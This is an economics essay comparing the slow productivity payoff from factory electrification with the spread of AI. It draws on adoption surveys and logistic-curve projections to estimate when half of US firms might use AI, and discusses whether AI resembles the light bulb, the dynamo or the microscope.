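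*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* makes a similar point about the learning and investment that a new technology requires. Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that AI is useless. They are also no evidence that AI will raise productivity later, because productivity also dips at a company whose redesign fails. David expected some of the money spent on a new technology to go into "blind alleys" that companies eventually abandon.

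### Objections to David's account

The economist Jack Triplett objected that the price of a given level of computer performance had fallen much faster than the price of electricity. If so, the forty-year delay with electricity is a poor guide to computers. David replied with an estimate that the price of computer services fell by 7.9 per cent a year from 1987 to 1993, close to the 7 per cent a year for electricity from 1899 to 1948. Triplett thought the estimate for computers was too low because it didn't properly account for the software sold with them. David answered that newer software was so large that it used up much of the computers' extra speed.

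The difference in price trends is much harder to dismiss for AI. Even in Zhu's hedonic index, one of the lower estimates of the decline, the price per token fell four times as fast as the price of electricity did during its fastest decline.

But David also had a better reply, that the pace of adoption depended on how easily factories could change everything around the motor. Even free electricity would have cut a factory's costs by at most about 3 per cent. This reply applies to AI as long as AI is a small expense that helps employees do their jobs. If AI can do a whole job, employers will compare its price with wages, which are a far larger cost than electricity was, and a fall in price could speed up adoption greatly.

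A second objection is that electricity may not explain all of the productivity growth in the 1920s. Devine describes the historian Alfred Chandler's argument that large companies run by salaried managers matured at about the same time. Ford, for example, took control of its own mines, glassmaking and rail freight. In five years it cut the time from ore in the ground to finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Better management could have raised productivity in factories that still had shafts.

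The available data can't fully separate these causes. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on how many machines had their own motor, so Devine dates the spread of unit drive from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of the electric utilities. David found that the switch to unit drive was strongly associated with the surge in productivity. But well-managed companies may have been the first to install the new motors, in which case the association overstates the motors' effect. There is good evidence that motors alone achieved little, but the evidence for how much companies gained by reorganising around them is weaker.

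### How quickly is AI spreading?

ChatGPT has spread far faster than electricity did. OpenAI released it in November 2022. It reported 100 million weekly users a year later and 800 million in October 2025. The number of users doubled about every eight months, which can't last long, because three more doublings would bring it to 6.4 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that about four in ten American adults used AI chatbots in March 2026. Electricity took roughly forty years to reach that share of American homes.

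Companies have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have recently used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18 per cent of firms used it between November 2025 and January 2026. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months.

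Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable with later ones, because the survey used to ask only about AI used in "producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The share was about 9 per cent in mid-2025 under the old question and 18 per cent at the end of the year under the new one. The change of question probably accounts for much of the increase.

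The result also depends on whether we count firms, jobs or people:

| Who uses AI | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| People who use generative AI for work | about 41% | November 2025 |

The first two rows come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* and the third from Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Weighting by employees raises the figure because large firms are more likely to use AI. The third row is higher still, perhaps because some employees use a chatbot at work without their employer reporting it. The surveys also use different definitions of AI and work, which may account for part of the gap.

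### Two logistic curves

If adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, the logarithm of the odds of adoption rises by the same amount every year. These log-odds are zero when adoption reaches 50 per cent. We can use their yearly rise to compare how fast two technologies spread, even if they are at different stages.

For electricity in factories, the log-odds of adoption rose from −2.98 in 1899 to 0.12 in 1919 and 1.29 in 1929, or about 0.15 a year. For AI in American firms, they rose from −1.52 to −1.27 in eight months, or about 0.38 a year, which is about two and a half times as fast. At that rate, the log-odds would reach 0 in another 3.4 years, and half of firms would use AI around the end of 2029. Electricity in factories took about ten years to go from 22 per cent, the share AI has reached, to 50 per cent.

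The date rests on only two data points for AI, so it is sensitive to rounding. If the true shares were 17.5 and 22.5 per cent, which round to 18 and either 22 or 23, the halfway mark would come in spring 2029; if they were 18.5 and 21.5 per cent, it would come in early 2031. The survey is also noisy. The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a share between 17 and 20 per cent from December to early May. TechInformed, citing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports just over 21 per cent for the second quarter.

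The projection also depends on the ceiling, since some firms may never have a use for AI. If only 60 per cent ever adopt it, the curve through the same two data points reaches half of all firms in 2031.

Nor did electricity follow a simple logistic curve. Its log-odds rose more and more slowly:

| Period | Yearly rise in log-odds, factory power |
|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | 0.29 |
| 1899–1909 | 0.19 |
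| 1909–1919 | 0.12 |
| 1919–1929 | 0.12 |

AI adoption may be slowing in the same way. Allen reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, under the old question. That raises the log-odds by at least 0.52, whatever the starting share, which is more than the recent 0.38 a year. This comparison is weak because the question changed. If AI's rate fell by another third, as electricity's did after 1909, half of firms would use AI in about 2031.

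Firms didn't expect a sudden jump either. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and TechInformed's figure for the second quarter was close to that. Their forecasts were less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share to grow by over a quarter in six months but it grew by 14 per cent.

A more serious weakness is that the two curves measure different things. A firm counts as an AI user if one employee uses a chatbot for one business function. Devine's figures measure horsepower, so a factory that used electricity for 1 per cent of its power added almost nothing to electricity's share. The closest equivalent for AI would be the share of all work that people do with the help of AI.

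The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite one such estimate in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electricity had a similar share of factory power in the 1890s. The share of working hours is probably much higher now, after two years of better models and more users. Still, the logistic forecast is only that half of firms might use AI for *something* by 2029, which they could do without reorganising any of their work.

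### Where the analogy holds, and where it fails

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which depends on how fast people and institutions can change. For example, an insurance company that wants AI to settle claims has to connect the AI to its records, decide who is responsible when a claim is wrongly refused, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but the company still has to do this work.

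The history of the personal computer supports them. David describes how companies often used new computers only as terminals for their old mainframes, much as factories had used electric motors to turn old shafts. Even writing a business letter became more complicated, since it now involved company formats, electronic archives, equipment maintenance and technical support. Software companies seem to have a similar problem with AI, since they produce much more code but only somewhat more releases.

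Most companies already have the equipment they need to use AI. To use electricity, factories needed wiring, motors and a supply of power, and in 1909 most of their motor capacity still ran on electricity they generated themselves. An office worker can open a chatbot in a browser, which helps explain why AI has reached many users quickly. But having the equipment speeds up only the first stage of adoption, in which the new technology does one step of an old process. Rebuilding the process still takes as much planning as it did with electricity.

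AI is also improving while it spreads. Electricity did the same, as steam turbines made power cheaper and better motors made unit drive more practical, but AI is changing much faster. Better models give companies more reasons to adopt AI, yet rapid improvement can also make them wait. For example, a redesign that costs $1 million and saves $600,000 a year pays for itself in 20 months, but if a new model makes it obsolete after one year, the company loses $400,000. David saw a milder form of this problem with computers, where constant new software disrupted the routines that make work efficient.

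The most important difference may be that AI, unlike an electric motor, can help with its own adoption. A language model can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions. If this help were already large, we would expect the log-odds of adoption to rise faster each year, but so far there is no sign that they do. OpenAI's researchers also still think AI is worse than they are at choosing what to work on, which is a large part of redesigning a company. For now, AI's ability to help is a reason to consider an early transformation more likely, but not to assume one.

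The delay before a new technology raises productivity may also have become shorter over time. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power raised British productivity only after 1830, decades after the start of the Industrial Revolution. Electricity took about 40 years from the first central stations to raise productivity, and computers took about 25 years from the microprocessor to the faster growth of the late 1990s. Kishtainy expects AI to raise productivity sooner than earlier technologies did, though perhaps not spectacularly. Three cases are too few for a forecast, and the length of each delay depends on which invention we count from, but these cases are a reason not to treat 40 years as the normal delay.

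### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

How long AI raises economic growth depends on what kind of invention it is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares it with three older inventions.

- **The light bulb** made workers more productive because they could see better. Once every workplace had bulbs, the gain remained but growth returned to its old rate.
- **The dynamo**, which generates electricity, was a general-purpose technology. It spread widely, kept improving and led to further inventions, such as the reorganised factory, so it could raise growth for longer.
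- **The microscope** was an invention that helped people make other discoveries. It could raise growth for longer still by making research cheaper.

If AI is like the light bulb and raises output per hour by 10 per cent over 20 years, it adds about half a percentage point to annual growth during those years and nothing afterwards. If AI is like the microscope, the 10 per cent could be only the start, because better research would keep producing new gains.

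Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope. Their evidence includes studies in which call centre workers became 14 per cent more productive with AI and programmers finished a task almost 56 per cent faster. These studies show that AI can save time on particular tasks, as a light bulb does. To argue that AI also resembles the dynamo and the microscope, Baily and colleagues rely on signs of new products, continuing improvement and use in research. AI's role in developing new AI models is now the clearest example of the microscope effect.

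A technology like the dynamo may not raise growth permanently. By David's figures, American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 per cent a year both from 1890 to 1929 and from 1929 to 1966. Electrification may have kept growth from slowing, but it didn't leave the economy growing much faster than before. If ideas keep getting harder to find, research tools such as the microscope must also keep improving, as AI has so far, to have a lasting effect on growth.

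Baily and colleagues also stress that the payoff depends on how fast companies adopt AI, and that the economy has usually been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies. They think that it is too early to say whether AI will raise economy-wide growth, and that generative AI may prove no more important than earlier advances in information technology.

National productivity figures can't yet settle the question. Output per hour in American businesses grew by roughly 2 to 3 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with an average of 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. AI could explain only part of the early increase. The estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor cite implies that AI had raised output per hour by a total of 0.1 to 0.9 per cent by August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT's release, which is at most about half a percentage point a year.

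On the logistic curve, adoption is fastest at the halfway mark. David shows that a technology that cuts costs should have its greatest effect on productivity growth slightly after that point, because each further saving is then a larger share of the remaining costs. But when 22 per cent of firms use a technology, it is already spreading about two-thirds as fast as it will at 50 per cent. If AI saved firms a lot of money as soon as they adopted it, we should therefore already see much of its eventual effect on productivity growth. A small effect today would mean either that the savings are small or that they come only after firms reorganise.

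To tell these apart, economists could compare firms that adopted AI at the same time, some of which redesigned their work while others only gave employees a chatbot. If the history of unit drive is a good guide, the firms that redesigned their work should see most of the gains.
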